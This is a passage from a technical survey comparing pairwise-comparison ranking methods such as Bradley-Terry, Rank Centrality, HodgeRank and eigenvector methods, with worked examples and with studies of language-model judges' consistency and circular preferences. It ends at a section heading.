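The arrangement of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Suppose 1,000 items form two groups with thousands of labels within each, but only one pair, with 20 labels, connects them. If those 20 labels split 10–10, the standard error of the pair's log-odds is 0.45, and labels within the groups cannot reduce it. The marker in such a graph stays in one group for a long time before crossing to the other.

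The spectral gap measures how quickly a walk that moves to a random opponent at each step becomes independent of its starting point. It is close to 0 when the graph has a bottleneck like this one. For a general graph, Negahban and colleagues' bound on the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the spectral gap, so halving the gap quadruples the bound. They advise anyone who can choose which pairs to compare to make the gap large.

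### Which method needs fewer labels?

A small average error does not guarantee a correct list of the best items, because the errors might be concentrated among those items. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, therefore bound the largest error of any item. They prove that Rank Centrality, and maximum likelihood with a penalty on squared scores, each identify the top K items exactly with a number of labels on the order of

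n log n / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference between the worths of the last item on the list and the first one off it, divided by the largest worth. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can succeed with a smaller order of labels. Halving Δ quadruples the requirement.

The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that every pair is equally likely to be selected, and that the ratio between the largest and smallest worths stays bounded as the number of items grows. It also doesn't specify the constant in front of the formula, so both methods could count as optimal even if one needed several times as many labels as the other.

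Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, work out the constants under nearly the same assumptions, and without needing a penalty for maximum likelihood. The number of labels required is proportional to an effective variance, which depends on the score range κ, the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and on the fraction f of items on the list. For maximum likelihood it is the largest value of

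1 / [f g(x) + (1 − f) g(y)], with g(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)²,

over all non-negative x and y that add up to at most κ. For Rank Centrality it is the largest value of

[f e^x + (1 − f) e^(−y)] / [f/(1 + e^(−x)) + (1 − f)/(1 + e^y)]²

over the same x and y. Here x and y are the distances from a borderline item to the items above and below it, and g is the information that one comparison provides. For the top quarter of the items, the formulas give these values:

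| Score range | Chance that best beats worst | Maximum likelihood | Rank Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 98% | 13.2 | 37.4 |

In the worst case, Rank Centrality needs about 8% more labels than maximum likelihood at a range of 2, and 2.8 times as many at a range of 4. The difference grows because the likelihood equation discounts each result by the two items' combined worth, while Rank Centrality gives all results the same weight. If all worths are equal, the discounts are too, and the methods perform equally well.

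This also explains why the 2017 simulations found almost no difference between the methods. They used only two values for the worths, and these were close together. Chen, Gao and Zhang ran new simulations with 200 items, in which maximum likelihood always did better, often by a lot. But the scores in their main simulations had a range of 10, so the odds of the best item beating the worst were about 22,000 to 1. Maximum likelihood's advantage should be much smaller among, say, four competent answers to one prompt.

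Fan, Lou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* that a two-step spectral method has the same variance as maximum likelihood in large samples. The method first computes scores with equal weights, then uses those scores to estimate the best weights and computes the scores again. This is essentially one repetition of Luce Spectral Ranking.

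Their theory fits preference data better because it allows a fixed, uneven set of comparisons with only one label each, but it needs somewhat stronger conditions to ensure enough information about every item. The proof that the variance matches that of maximum likelihood covers random comparisons and assumes that the choice model is correct. For a data set of ordinary size, these results give little reason to prefer a spectral method to maximum likelihood, except as a quick way to get a good starting point.

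### When extra comparisons weaken the guarantees

Real comparisons are rarely spread evenly across pairs. For example, chess players meet opponents from their own country more often. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) models this with an adversary who can make any pair more likely to be compared, but never less likely, and who cannot falsify labels. The adversary can represent ordinary causes of uneven sampling as well as an attacker. If researchers add new items halfway through a study, for instance, the original items will have more comparisons with each other.

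Adding honest labels can shrink the spectral gap. Suppose the items form two equal groups, and each item has ten opponents in each group. A walk that moves to a random opponent crosses between the groups half the time. If each item then gets 30 more opponents in its own group, the walk crosses only one time in five. The data are no worse, because the labels between the groups are as informative as before, but any guarantee that relies on the spectral gap becomes weaker.

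Lee and colleagues prove that Rank Centrality keeps its usual error bound if the spectral gap stays above a fixed level and no item's comparisons are too concentrated on a few opponents. Some clustered graphs meet both conditions. For those that don't, the researchers give overrepresented pairs less weight. Suitable weights must exist because randomly deleting the extra comparisons an adversary added would leave an evenly sampled graph, and reducing a comparison's weight partly deletes it. On sufficiently dense graphs, one such weighting gives the same error bound as even sampling.

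This protects against an uneven choice of pairs, as long as the results still follow the Bradley-Terry model. It would not help if someone kept only the comparisons that a favoured item had won.

### Judges of unequal reliability

Combining labels from several judges can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if every judge follows it and agrees on the order. Suppose one judge follows the model and another flips a coin. When the score difference is 2, the first judge prefers the better item 88% of the time, so the pooled share is 69%, with log-odds of 0.80. When the difference is 4, the pooled share is 74%, with log-odds of 1.05. Under the model, doubling the score difference would double the log-odds, but the coin-flipper's labels compress large differences more than small ones.

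In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) study this problem with a jury of eight small language models. The models compared every pair of summaries in both orders on SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. The researchers scored each method by the rank correlation (multiplied by 100) between its ranking and human ratings, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

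A language model's output gives a probability for each of the two answers. A "hard" Bradley-Terry fit rounds this to a win or a loss, while a "soft" fit counts a probability of 0.7 as seven tenths of a win. For individual judges, the hard fit did better for six of the eight. For the pooled jury, the soft fit did better:

| Method | Rank correlation with humans, all eight judges |
|---|---|
| Average of stated probabilities | 45.15 |
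| Hard Bradley-Terry | 47.34 |
| Crowd-BT | 48.35 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry | 49.40 |
| BT-σ | 50.50 |

Qian and colleagues' explanation is that a single judge's probabilities often contradict each other, so rounding them removes more noise than information. Pooling judges averages out some of the contradictions, which makes the sizes of the probabilities useful.

They also credit the Bradley-Terry model for the improvement over simple averaging, but this is doubtful. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the model ranks items by their win totals, so the soft fit should give the same order as an average of the same probabilities. The roughly four-point difference probably comes from a correction for position bias, which averages each pair's probabilities over the two orders of presentation. The researchers describe applying this correction to all the Bradley-Terry fits, but not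 to the simple average.

Crowd-BT, an older method, treats each judge as a mixture of a skilled judge and a random one. BT-σ, which Qian and colleagues propose, instead gives each judge k a noise level σ(k) and assumes that

log-odds of i over j for judge k = [s(i) − s(j)] / σ(k).

The method estimates the scores and noise levels together, without human ratings. With complete comparisons, this amounts to ranking items by a weighted average of the judges' probabilities, with weights of 1/σ(k).

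The gains are modest. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, scored 50.40 with a soft fit, beating the equally weighted jury and doing almost as well as BT-σ. The practical benefit of BT-σ is finding out which judges to trust without human ratings.

The estimated weights measure consistency more than accuracy. Across the eight judges, they correlated at 0.90 with freedom from cycles and at 0.72 with agreement with humans. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently prefer longer summaries, BT-σ will keep that bias. The method also needs access to each model's internal probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

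Judges can also differ in what they value. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a coding expert and two general-purpose judges. One answer is correct but terse, and another is polished but has a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, and each of the other judges prefers the polished one 85% of the time. If their labels are pooled equally, the correct answer wins only 31% of comparisons. Collecting more labels makes the polished answer more certain to rank first. Giving each judge a separate noise level σ doesn't help, because no positive value of σ can reverse a preference.

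Yu and colleagues add a term for each judge's own tastes:

log-odds of i over j for judge k = γ(k) [μ(i) − μ(j)] + u(k) · [v(i) − v(j)].

The consensus scores are μ, and γ(k) is how strongly judge k responds to them. The vector v(i) describes features of item i on which the judges disagree, and u(k) describes how much judge k likes those features. To separate these parts, the main version of the method needs a connected comparison graph for every judge, and its confidence intervals rely on repeated comparisons. Few preference data sets have either. In the coding example, the method recovers the expert's preference for the correct answer, but the polished answer still ranks first in the consensus.

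## When do the methods disagree, and why?

The methods always agree when some set of scores fits the data exactly. *The incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process and Bradley-Terry model* (Gyarmati, Orbán-Mihálykó and colleagues, 2022) proves this for Bradley-Terry, the principal eigenvector and logarithmic least squares, which is HodgeRank with log-odds as margins. If the comparison graph is connected and the odds multiply to 1 around each loop, all three methods return the same weights, even if some pairs were never compared.

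When scores fit every observed share exactly, they maximize the likelihood, because each pair's term in the log-likelihood is largest when the model's probability equals the observed share. The same scores reduce HodgeRank's squared error to zero. For the eigenvector method, missing entries are usually filled with the values that make the matrix most consistent. Here those values make it perfectly consistent, so its eigenvector gives the same weights. Rank Centrality agrees too, because its random walk then satisfies detailed balance.

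Unless a result is unanimous, the methods can disagree only when the comparison graph contains a loop with conflicting results around it.

A mild conflict among the comparisons may not be enough to make the methods rank items differently. Gyarmati and colleagues start with four items whose probabilities follow Bradley-Terry exactly, then cut the best item's chance of beating the second best from 73% to 53%. The weights become 0.466, 0.284, 0.140 and 0.109 under Bradley-Terry, 0.484, 0.276, 0.135 and 0.105 under least squares, and 0.485, 0.279, 0.132 and 0.103 under the eigenvector method. All three methods give the same order, and no item's weight differs by more than 0.02 between them. Dropping two of the six pairs changes the weights but not the order.

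In simulations with up to six items, Gyarmati and colleagues found that the sets of pairs that work best for least squares and the eigenvector method also work best for Bradley-Terry. With n items and only n − 1 comparisons, for example, it is best to compare one item with each of the others.

### One label can decide first place

Every method ranks C third and D last among the four responses, but the methods disagree about the order of A and B. The table shows A's lead over B on the log-odds scale, first with the actual 19–1 result between A and D, then with one of those labels changed to make it 18–2.

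| Method | Order | A's lead at 19–1 | A's lead at 18–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | B, A, C, D | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Rank Centrality | B, A, C, D | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Inverted left eigenvector | B, A, C, D | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| HodgeRank, log-odds | A, B, C, D | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Principal eigenvector | A, B, C, D | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Changing the one label makes HodgeRank rank B first, because A's score falls from 0.68 to 0.50 while B's stays at 0.57. The principal eigenvector method still ranks A slightly ahead. At 17–3, all five methods rank B first.

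The methods respond so differently because they measure a win on different scales. Going from 18–2 to 19–1 raises A's share of wins by 0.05, its log-odds by 0.75 and its odds by 10. Going from 10–10 to 11–9 raises the share by the same 0.05, but the log-odds by only 0.20 and the odds by only 0.22. The extra win in the lopsided case therefore changes log-odds nearly four times as much and odds 45 times as much. Rank Centrality uses shares, and Bradley-Terry's order here depends on win totals. HodgeRank uses log-odds, and the principal eigenvector uses odds, although it multiplies them by D's small weight. The inverted left eigenvector uses D's odds of beating A, which fall only from 0.11 to 0.05 when A goes from 18–2 to 19–1.

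Under Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality, no result against D could put A first. Even if A had won 20–0, it would have 39 wins in total to B's 40, so Bradley-Terry would still rank B first. Rank Centrality would also keep B ahead, by 0.08. The methods therefore differ in whether an overwhelming win over a weak opponent can make up for a loss elsewhere. Under HodgeRank and the principal eigenvector, it can if the win is lopsided enough. For HodgeRank to rank A first, A needs odds of about 12 against D, which falls between the odds for an 18–2 result and a 19–1 result.

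### Bradley-Terry as reweighted least squares

The equations for Bradley-Terry and HodgeRank differ only in how much weight they give each pair, even though Bradley-Terry maximises a probability and HodgeRank minimises squared errors.

With log-odds as margins, HodgeRank's scores satisfy, for each item i,

Σ n(i,j) [m(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))] = 0,

summed over i's opponents. Writing y(i,j) for the share of comparisons that i won against j, we can put the condition for maximum likelihood, that expected wins equal observed wins, in a similar form:

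Σ n(i,j) [y(i,j) − p(i,j)] = 0.

The logistic curve turns log-odds into probabilities. It turns the observed margin m(i,j) into y(i,j), and the score difference s(i) − s(j) into p(i,j). Let c(i,j) be the slope of the straight line between these two points on the curve:

c(i,j) = [y(i,j) − p(i,j)] / [m(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))].

Substituting this into the likelihood condition gives

Σ n(i,j) c(i,j) [m(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))] = 0.

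This is HodgeRank's equation on the same graph with the same margins, except that each pair has weight n(i,j) c(i,j) instead of n(i,j). The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens towards both ends, so pairs with lopsided results get less weight.

At the maximum likelihood scores for the four responses, c is 0.249 for A–B, 0.246 for A–C, 0.223 for C–D, 0.209 for B–C, 0.152 for B–D and 0.094 for A–D. The 19–1 result counts only 38% as much as the 11–9 result, whereas HodgeRank counts them equally. This difference in weighting fully accounts for the difference between the two rankings. Weighting each pair by the reciprocal of its sampling variance also puts B first, and gives the 19–1 result only 19% of the weight of the 11–9 result.

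The weights depend on the scores, so we compute them iteratively. Starting from HodgeRank's scores, we compute the weights, solve the least-squares problem again, and recompute the weights from the new scores. The first reweighting puts B ahead, at 0.56 to 0.42. The second gives 0.57 and 0.46, and maximum likelihood gives 0.57 and 0.45.

Statisticians normally use a slightly different version, called iteratively reweighted least squares, which adjusts the margins as well as the weights in each round. If all the scores start equal, the first round is the same as running HodgeRank with differences in shares as margins and doubling the scores, which gives 0.50 for B, 0.40 for A, −0.05 for C and −0.85 for D. A second round brings all four within 0.01 of their maximum likelihood values. Bradley-Terry is thus closely related to HodgeRank with log-odds and to HodgeRank with shares, and like the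 version with shares, it ranks B first.

The link also explains why Bradley-Terry can handle a unanimous result that makes HodgeRank fail. As a record approaches 20–0, the margin grows without limit, but its weight shrinks towards zero and their product stays finite.

It also gives a rough test of whether the choice between the two methods matters. If all the observed and fitted shares lie between 30% and 70%, c stays between 0.21 and 0.25, so the weights are nearly equal and the scores will be close. The scores can differ greatly only if some results are lopsided and also conflict with other results, because the weights of lopsided results hardly matter when those results fit in with the rest.

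### Any two rankings from one matrix

Tran compares the principal eigenvector and HodgeRank with a third method, the tropical eigenvector, which Elsner and van den Driessche proposed for ranking. It replaces the sum in Saaty's equation by a maximum:

λ w(i) = max a(i,j) w(j),

taken over all items j. Each opponent still provides an estimate of i's weight, but only the largest estimate counts. The eigenvalue λ is the largest geometric mean of the judgments around any loop, so it measures the worst contradiction in the matrix. Its logarithm is also the smallest possible value for the largest error on the log scale, and the tropical eigenvector achieves that value.

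In the matrix of odds for the four responses, the worst loop runs from A to D to C and back to A. Its odds of 19, 8/12 and 12/8 multiply to 19, and the cube root is 2.67. The logarithms of the tropical weights, shifted to sum to zero, are 0.75 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.17 for C and −1.21 for D. The differences between these scores are off from the observed margins by at most 0.98, which is the logarithm of 2.67, while HodgeRank's score difference between A and C is off by 1.16.

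With three items, all three methods give identical scores, however inconsistent the judgments. With four or more, they can disagree. Tran's first theorem shows that for any two of the methods and any two rankings, even exact opposites, there is a reciprocal matrix for which the first method gives the first ranking and the second method gives the second.

The proof for HodgeRank and the tropical eigenvector starts with a table of margins in which every row sums to zero. HodgeRank ties all the items because the table contains only contradictions, but the tropical eigenvector still ranks them because it depends on where the contradictions are. Tran then adds a very small consistent table with the ranking HodgeRank is meant to produce. HodgeRank's scores are additive, so they now follow that ranking, while the tropical scores move too little to change their order. Relabelling the items produces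 every other combination of the two rankings.

Tran compares the result to Arrow's impossibility theorem, the theorem that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and concludes that the methods are fundamentally different. But the result shows only that such matrices exist, not how often they occur or whether anyone would trust a ranking based on them. In the matrices from this proof, the score differences that determine HodgeRank's order can be tiny compared with the contradictions. In that case, a user could see from HodgeRank's residuals that the order means little.

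The methods can still disagree when the consistency ratio is low. Tran gives a matrix of four items in which no judgment is stronger than 1.57 to 1. Its consistency index is 0.071, which gives a ratio of about 0.08, below Saaty's limit of 0.1. HodgeRank and the principal eigenvector rank the items 3, 4, 1, 2, but the tropical eigenvector ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. However, the weights are close. The highest exceeds the lowest by only 20% under the principal eigenvector, 23% under HodgeRank and 3% under the tropical eigenvector.

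### One family of methods

Tran's second theorem shows that the three methods are closely related. Suppose we raise every entry of the matrix to a power k, find the principal eigenvector, and raise each weight to the power 1/k to return to the original scale. With k = 1, this is Saaty's method. Tran proves that the weights approach HodgeRank's row geometric means as k goes to 0. Earlier work had shown that they approach the tropical eigenvector as k goes to infinity, if that eigenvector is unique.

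When k is small, an entry with margin m becomes exp(km), which is very close to 1 + km. The matrix is then nearly all ones, and the items' weights differ only through the sums of their margins, which HodgeRank also uses. When k is large, the largest term in each sum in the eigenvector equation is much larger than the rest, so the sum is approximately equal to that term.

Tran considers positive powers, but k = −1 also gives a familiar method. Inverting every entry of a reciprocal matrix swaps its rows and columns, and the power 1/k then inverts the weights. The result is the inverted left eigenvector. For the four responses, A's lead over B grows steadily with k:

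| Power k | Method | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Inverted left eigenvector | −0.13 |
| Towards 0 | HodgeRank | 0.11 |
| 1 | Principal eigenvector | 0.32 |
| 2 | Eigenvector of squared odds | 0.40 |
| Towards infinity | Tropical eigenvector | 0.46 |

Higher powers give more influence to A's big win over D, and negative powers give more to its loss to C.

The family also shows how extreme the judgments in the worst cases can be. To prove the first theorem for HodgeRank and the principal eigenvector, Tran takes a matrix on which HodgeRank and the tropical eigenvector disagree and raises each entry to the same high power. HodgeRank's order stays the same, while the principal eigenvector's order comes to match the tropical eigenvector's. In the four-item example above, this happens only at a power of about 30, which turns a judgment of 1.57 into one of about 750,000.

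Under more ordinary conditions, the methods give similar results. The published version of Tran's second paper shows that HodgeRank is a linear approximation of the principal eigenvector if the errors in the judgments are independent and follow the same distribution. With many items and large enough score differences, the two give the same order.

### How much do they disagree on real data?

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 language models. Each model attempted four sets of 30 olympiad-style mathematics problems, 80 times per problem. One model beats another on an attempt if it solves the problem and the other does not. Otherwise they tie.

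The researchers compared each ranking with the order by average accuracy, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ over the other methods was between 0.93 and 0.95 on each problem set. For 20 models without ties, a τ of 0.95 means that about 5 of the 190 pairs are ordered differently. Between 19 and 34 methods matched the accuracy order exactly. The lowest τ, 0.68, came from variants of minimax, a voting rule.

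Much of this agreement arises because every model attempts every problem. One model's wins over another minus its losses therefore equal the difference in the number of problems they solved. If the margin between two models is the share of problems won minus the share lost, the data are perfectly consistent and HodgeRank must rank the models by accuracy. Rank Centrality must give the same order if ties count as half a win. Preference labels need not be consistent in this way, so they don't guarantee that the methods will agree.

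How a method treated margins and ties mattered more than which family it belonged to. HodgeRank matched the accuracy order on all four problem sets when it used differences in shares, but on only two when it used log-odds. A version of Bradley-Terry that models ties matched the order on all four, while the plain version, which discards ties, matched it on one.

More data would not necessarily remove such differences. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with eight problems, of which model X solves six, Y five and Z two. Leaving out ties, X beats Y 3–2 and Z 6–2, while Y beats Z 3–0. Bradley-Terry ranks Y narrowly ahead of X, although X solves more problems, and repeating the same results any number of times does not change this ranking.

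With a single attempt per problem, chance mattered far more than the choice among the main methods. On the four sets combined, the average τ with the full accuracy order was 0.865 for Rank Centrality and PageRank, 0.862 for HodgeRank with differences in shares, and 0.860 for HodgeRank with log-odds. The standard deviation across sets of attempts was about 0.05.

*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of ranking papers from the same sparse set of comparisons. The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare research papers by their titles and abstracts. The model judged 5% of the possible pairs among 634 submissions to the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, or about 32 comparisons per paper. The researchers then turned these judgments into rankings with each method and compared the rankings with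 human reviewers' average scores.

The eigenvector method here uses a network of wins and losses, unlike Saaty's, which uses a matrix of ratios. Katz centrality counts chains of wins in the same network and discounts longer chains. The last column of the table, MAP@20, measures how many of the 20 top-ranked papers were above the acceptance threshold, giving more weight to those ranked higher.

| Method | Rank correlation with reviewers | MAP@20 |
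|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, maximum likelihood | 0.409 | 0.708 |
| Bradley-Terry with a prior | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Thurstone | 0.409 | 0.606 |
| PageRank | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.407 | 0.458 |
| Katz centrality | 0.410 | 0.456 |

Over the whole list, the choice among these methods made almost no difference, though HITS, another network method, did worse, with a correlation of 0.364. The choice also made little difference to decisions to accept or reject, with 71.9% correct under Bradley-Terry and 70.7% under eigenvector centrality, a difference of about eight papers.

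The top 20 varied much more, and Zheng and colleagues chose maximum likelihood because it had the best overall results. But adding a prior to the same Bradley-Terry model lowered MAP@20 by 0.12 while slightly improving the correlation over the full list. A prior matters most for papers with few losses, and MAP@20 depends on only 20 papers from one conference. The differences in the last column are therefore better evidence that the top of a sparse ranking is unstable than that maximum likelihood finds the best papers.

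## What do the methods do with circular preferences?

Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 8 to 2. Every item has ten wins and ten losses, so every method gives all three the same score. The scores would also be equal if each pair had split 5–5, so the scores alone cannot show whether the judges saw no difference or had strong circular preferences.

Bradley-Terry fits 50% to every pair. Its 95% interval for X's chance of beating Y runs from 27% to 73%, which excludes the observed 80%. More labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the results were 800–200 instead of 8–2, it would run from 47.5% to 52.5%. The problem shows up only in a separate goodness-of-fit test. The test used for the four responses gives 10.8 here, and a value that large would occur about 0.1% of the time if the model were true.

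The analytic hierarchy process and HodgeRank both measure inconsistency as part of the method. In the analytic hierarchy process, the matrix of odds has a largest eigenvalue of 5.25, which gives a consistency index of 1.125. The average index for random three-item matrices is a little over 0.5, so the consistency ratio is about 2, twenty times the customary limit of 0.1. HodgeRank assigns all of the squared margins to the curl part and none to the scores.

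### Ask again, report the residual, or decline to rank

In the analytic hierarchy process, the usual response to a high ratio is to ask the judge again. This works well for slips, such as entering a judgment the wrong way round. It is riskier when the judge meant the original answers, because a judge who knows the answers must be consistent can revise them to fit without changing their mind.

HodgeRank's users report the residual next to the ranking, but its size alone doesn't show whether it is larger than chance would produce. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, turn it into a formal test. Their statistic is

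R = Σ n(i,j) r(i,j)²,

where r(i,j) is the residual for a pair and the sum runs over the compared pairs. If a set of scores describes the true margins and the errors are normal, R follows the distribution of a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. There is one variable for each compared pair beyond the n − 1 needed to connect the items. One simulates this distribution and rejects the scores if R is larger than 95% of the simulated values. The main version is for numerical margins, such as points in basketball, and it found persistent cycles among NBA teams.

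The test can miss a few cycles among many items. Singh and Davidov show that, with n items and a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the test can detect cycles only if the average squared cyclic part per pair is at least on the order of 1/n. A single cycle of fixed strength adds only on the order of 1/n² to that average, so a large data set can pass even if three of its items form a strong cycle. They also conclude that the test works only if the compared pairs include an inconsistent triangle. That seems too strict, because a loop of four items with no triangles can also leave a large residual.

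The third option is to leave some or all of the items unranked. Jiang and colleagues hold that when the residual is large, there may be no reasonable global ranking. With the four responses, for example, one could place D last and leave the other three unranked.

### Where cycles come from

Even a judge who follows Bradley-Terry exactly will sometimes produce cycles by chance. With one label per pair, the two directions of a cycle are equally probable under the model, so the chance of a cycle among i, j and k is

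2 p(i,j) p(j,k) p(k,i).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each pair among three items is compared once, the probability of a cycle is 25% when the items are equal. It is 13% if their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and 3% if they are 0, 2 and 4. Chance cycles therefore occur mostly among items of similar quality.

Condorcet's paradox is another source of cycles. Suppose three voters rate three essays out of ten:

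| Voter | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The first and third voters prefer X to Y, the first and second prefer Y to Z, and the second and third prefer Z to X, so the majorities form a cycle. This cycle appears only when we reduce the ratings to votes. The average ratings give a clear order, X, Y, Z, and HodgeRank would find no curl if it used average rating differences as margins, because each voter's rating differences are consistent and averaging keeps them consistent.

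That doesn't prove X is best. If the third voter had given Z a 10 and X a 4, every voter's ranking would be the same, but Z would have the highest average. Averaging the ratings avoids the cycle only by treating a point as meaning the same thing to everyone.

If we replace the voters with accuracy, brevity and tone, the same table describes a single judge who prefers whichever essay is better on more criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) similarly treats six measures, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters on language models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It concludes that cycles are widespread once accuracy and efficiency are combined. However, it counts a subject as cyclic if any three of the six measures produce a cycle among any three models. The result therefore shows that cycles are easy to find, but it is weaker evidence of how often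 three measures chosen in advance would produce them.

A judge may also use different criteria for different pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this situational preference. They had a language model write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers. The share of pairs whose verdict depended on the order of presentation fell by 16%, and the number of verdicts that had to change to make the whole set consistent fell by 11%. Shifting criteria therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

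The right response to circular preferences depends on their source, since collecting more labels removes only the cycles due to chance. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which proposes a way to clean up AI judges' labels for training, assumes that most cycles are random errors. It acknowledges that the method may filter out valid preferences when cycles are genuine. One way it suggests to tell genuine cycles from random errors is to check whether the same circular pattern recurs across samples.

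### The coefficient of consistency

Kendall and Babington Smith proposed the standard measure of circularity in 1940. It applies when every pair has one winner and there are no ties. A circular triad is a set of three items that form a cycle. If item i beats s(i) others, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(i)(s(i) − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triads. In a transitive triad exactly one item beats both others, so the sum counts the transitive ones, and the difference is the number of circular ones. The largest possible value of T is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n. The coefficient of consistency is

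ζ = 1 − T / T(max),

which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

Among the four responses, A, B and C each beat two others by majority and D beats none. This gives T = 4 − 3 = 1, out of a maximum of 2, so ζ is 0.5, the same as the average for four items when every result is a coin flip. Coin flips make a quarter of all triads circular on average, whatever the number of items, but the average ζ falls to 0.09 for 30 items. Values of ζ for small sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. For large sets, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triads that are circular.

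*Can LLMs Rank?* describes ζ as a summary of the size of the curl, and says that curl is negligible when ζ is near 1. This isn't true of the labels that ζ uses. If each win counts as plus one and each loss as minus one, a transitive triad has a curl of 1 in absolute value, because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while a circular one has a curl of 3. The squared curls therefore add up to the number of triads plus 8T. Dividing by n gives the squared residuals, and dividing again by the number of pairs gives the curl share of the squared margins:

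(n − 2)/(3n) + 16T / [n²(n − 1)].

For a fixed number of items, the curl share rises linearly with T, so it and ζ give the same ranking of judges. But the curl share is above zero even for a perfect order. With thirty items in a perfect order, ζ is 1 and the curl share is 31%.

With log-odds as margins, even the order can differ. The coefficient is the same whether a majority is 11–9 or 20–0. It also doesn't reflect conflicting margins in triangles such as A, C and D, whose majorities agree on an order.

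Ties create more kinds of inconsistency. For example, a judge may call X equal to Y and Y equal to Z, but prefer X to Z. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four triads among four items can be inconsistent when ties are allowed, compared with at most two without ties.

### How common are cycles?

*Can LLMs Rank?* measures ζ for three small language models that decided which of two people should get help first. The people came from assessments of homeless single adults, families and young people in St. Louis, and from 500 emergency-department visits. Each model judged a random 40% of the pairs, and the researchers estimated ζ from triads whose three pairs had all been judged. They then repeated this with a new sample of pairs and compared the two Rank Centrality rankings using Kendall's τ. The table shows the results for families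 and emergency patients, with the share of circular triads calculated from ζ.

| Judge | Families: ζ | Circular triads | τ between runs | Emergency: ζ | Circular triads | τ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.867 | 3.4% | 0.880 | 0.900 | 2.5% | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.815 | 4.6% | 0.885 | 0.839 | 4.0% | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 5.2% | 0.930 | 0.819 | 4.5% | 0.897 |

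Consistency within a run and stability between runs are different properties. A judge who follows a new random order in each run has a ζ of 1 but no stability, while one who repeats the same circular answers in every run is stable but inconsistent. The researchers conclude that the models show a real trade-off, with Llama the most consistent within runs and Qwen the most stable between them. The difference in stability is substantial for families, but for emergency patients and young people Qwen's lead over Llama is less than 0.003, from only two runs.

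They also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they included more people. Under a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, the share would fall in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of people, so they infer that the models' errors lack Bradley-Terry's structure. But they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets of the same data. For any judge, the expected share of circular triads in a random subset equals the share in the full set, so this test could not show whether the errors have that structure.

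They advise having the model judge all 435 pairs among 30 items before paying for a full ranking. If ζ is high and the rankings are unstable, they suggest collecting more comparisons. If ζ is low, they say no amount of extra data will fix the inconsistency. That is too pessimistic if the errors are independent, because repeating each comparison and taking the majority would remove many of the cycles. The claim is more plausible for a model that gives nearly the same answer every time.

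Other studies count ties as well as cycles. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) showed a language-model judge each pair of responses in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. They counted two kinds of transitivity violation. In the first, X beats Y and Y beats Z, but X fails to beat Z. In the second, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X and Z don't tie. The table shows the percentage of sets of four or five responses with at least one violation, before and after the researchers changed how they combined the two verdicts.

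| Judge | Sets of 4, before | Sets of 4, after | Sets of 5, before | Sets of 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

These figures look worse than those in the triage study partly because a set of five contains ten triads, and one circular triad is enough for the whole set to count as circular. The 7.2% for the largest Llama model could mean that as few as 1.8% of triads are circular.

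Wang and colleagues trace most of the violations to ties. They add the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie across the two orders and pick the most probable outcome, which leaves fewer ties. This also raised agreement with the reference preferences, from 72% to 79% for the smallest model and from 80% to 82% for the 70-billion-parameter one. However, a tie always counted as wrong when the reference had a winner, so breaking ties in any reasonable way would produce some of this improvement.

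### Are people any more consistent?

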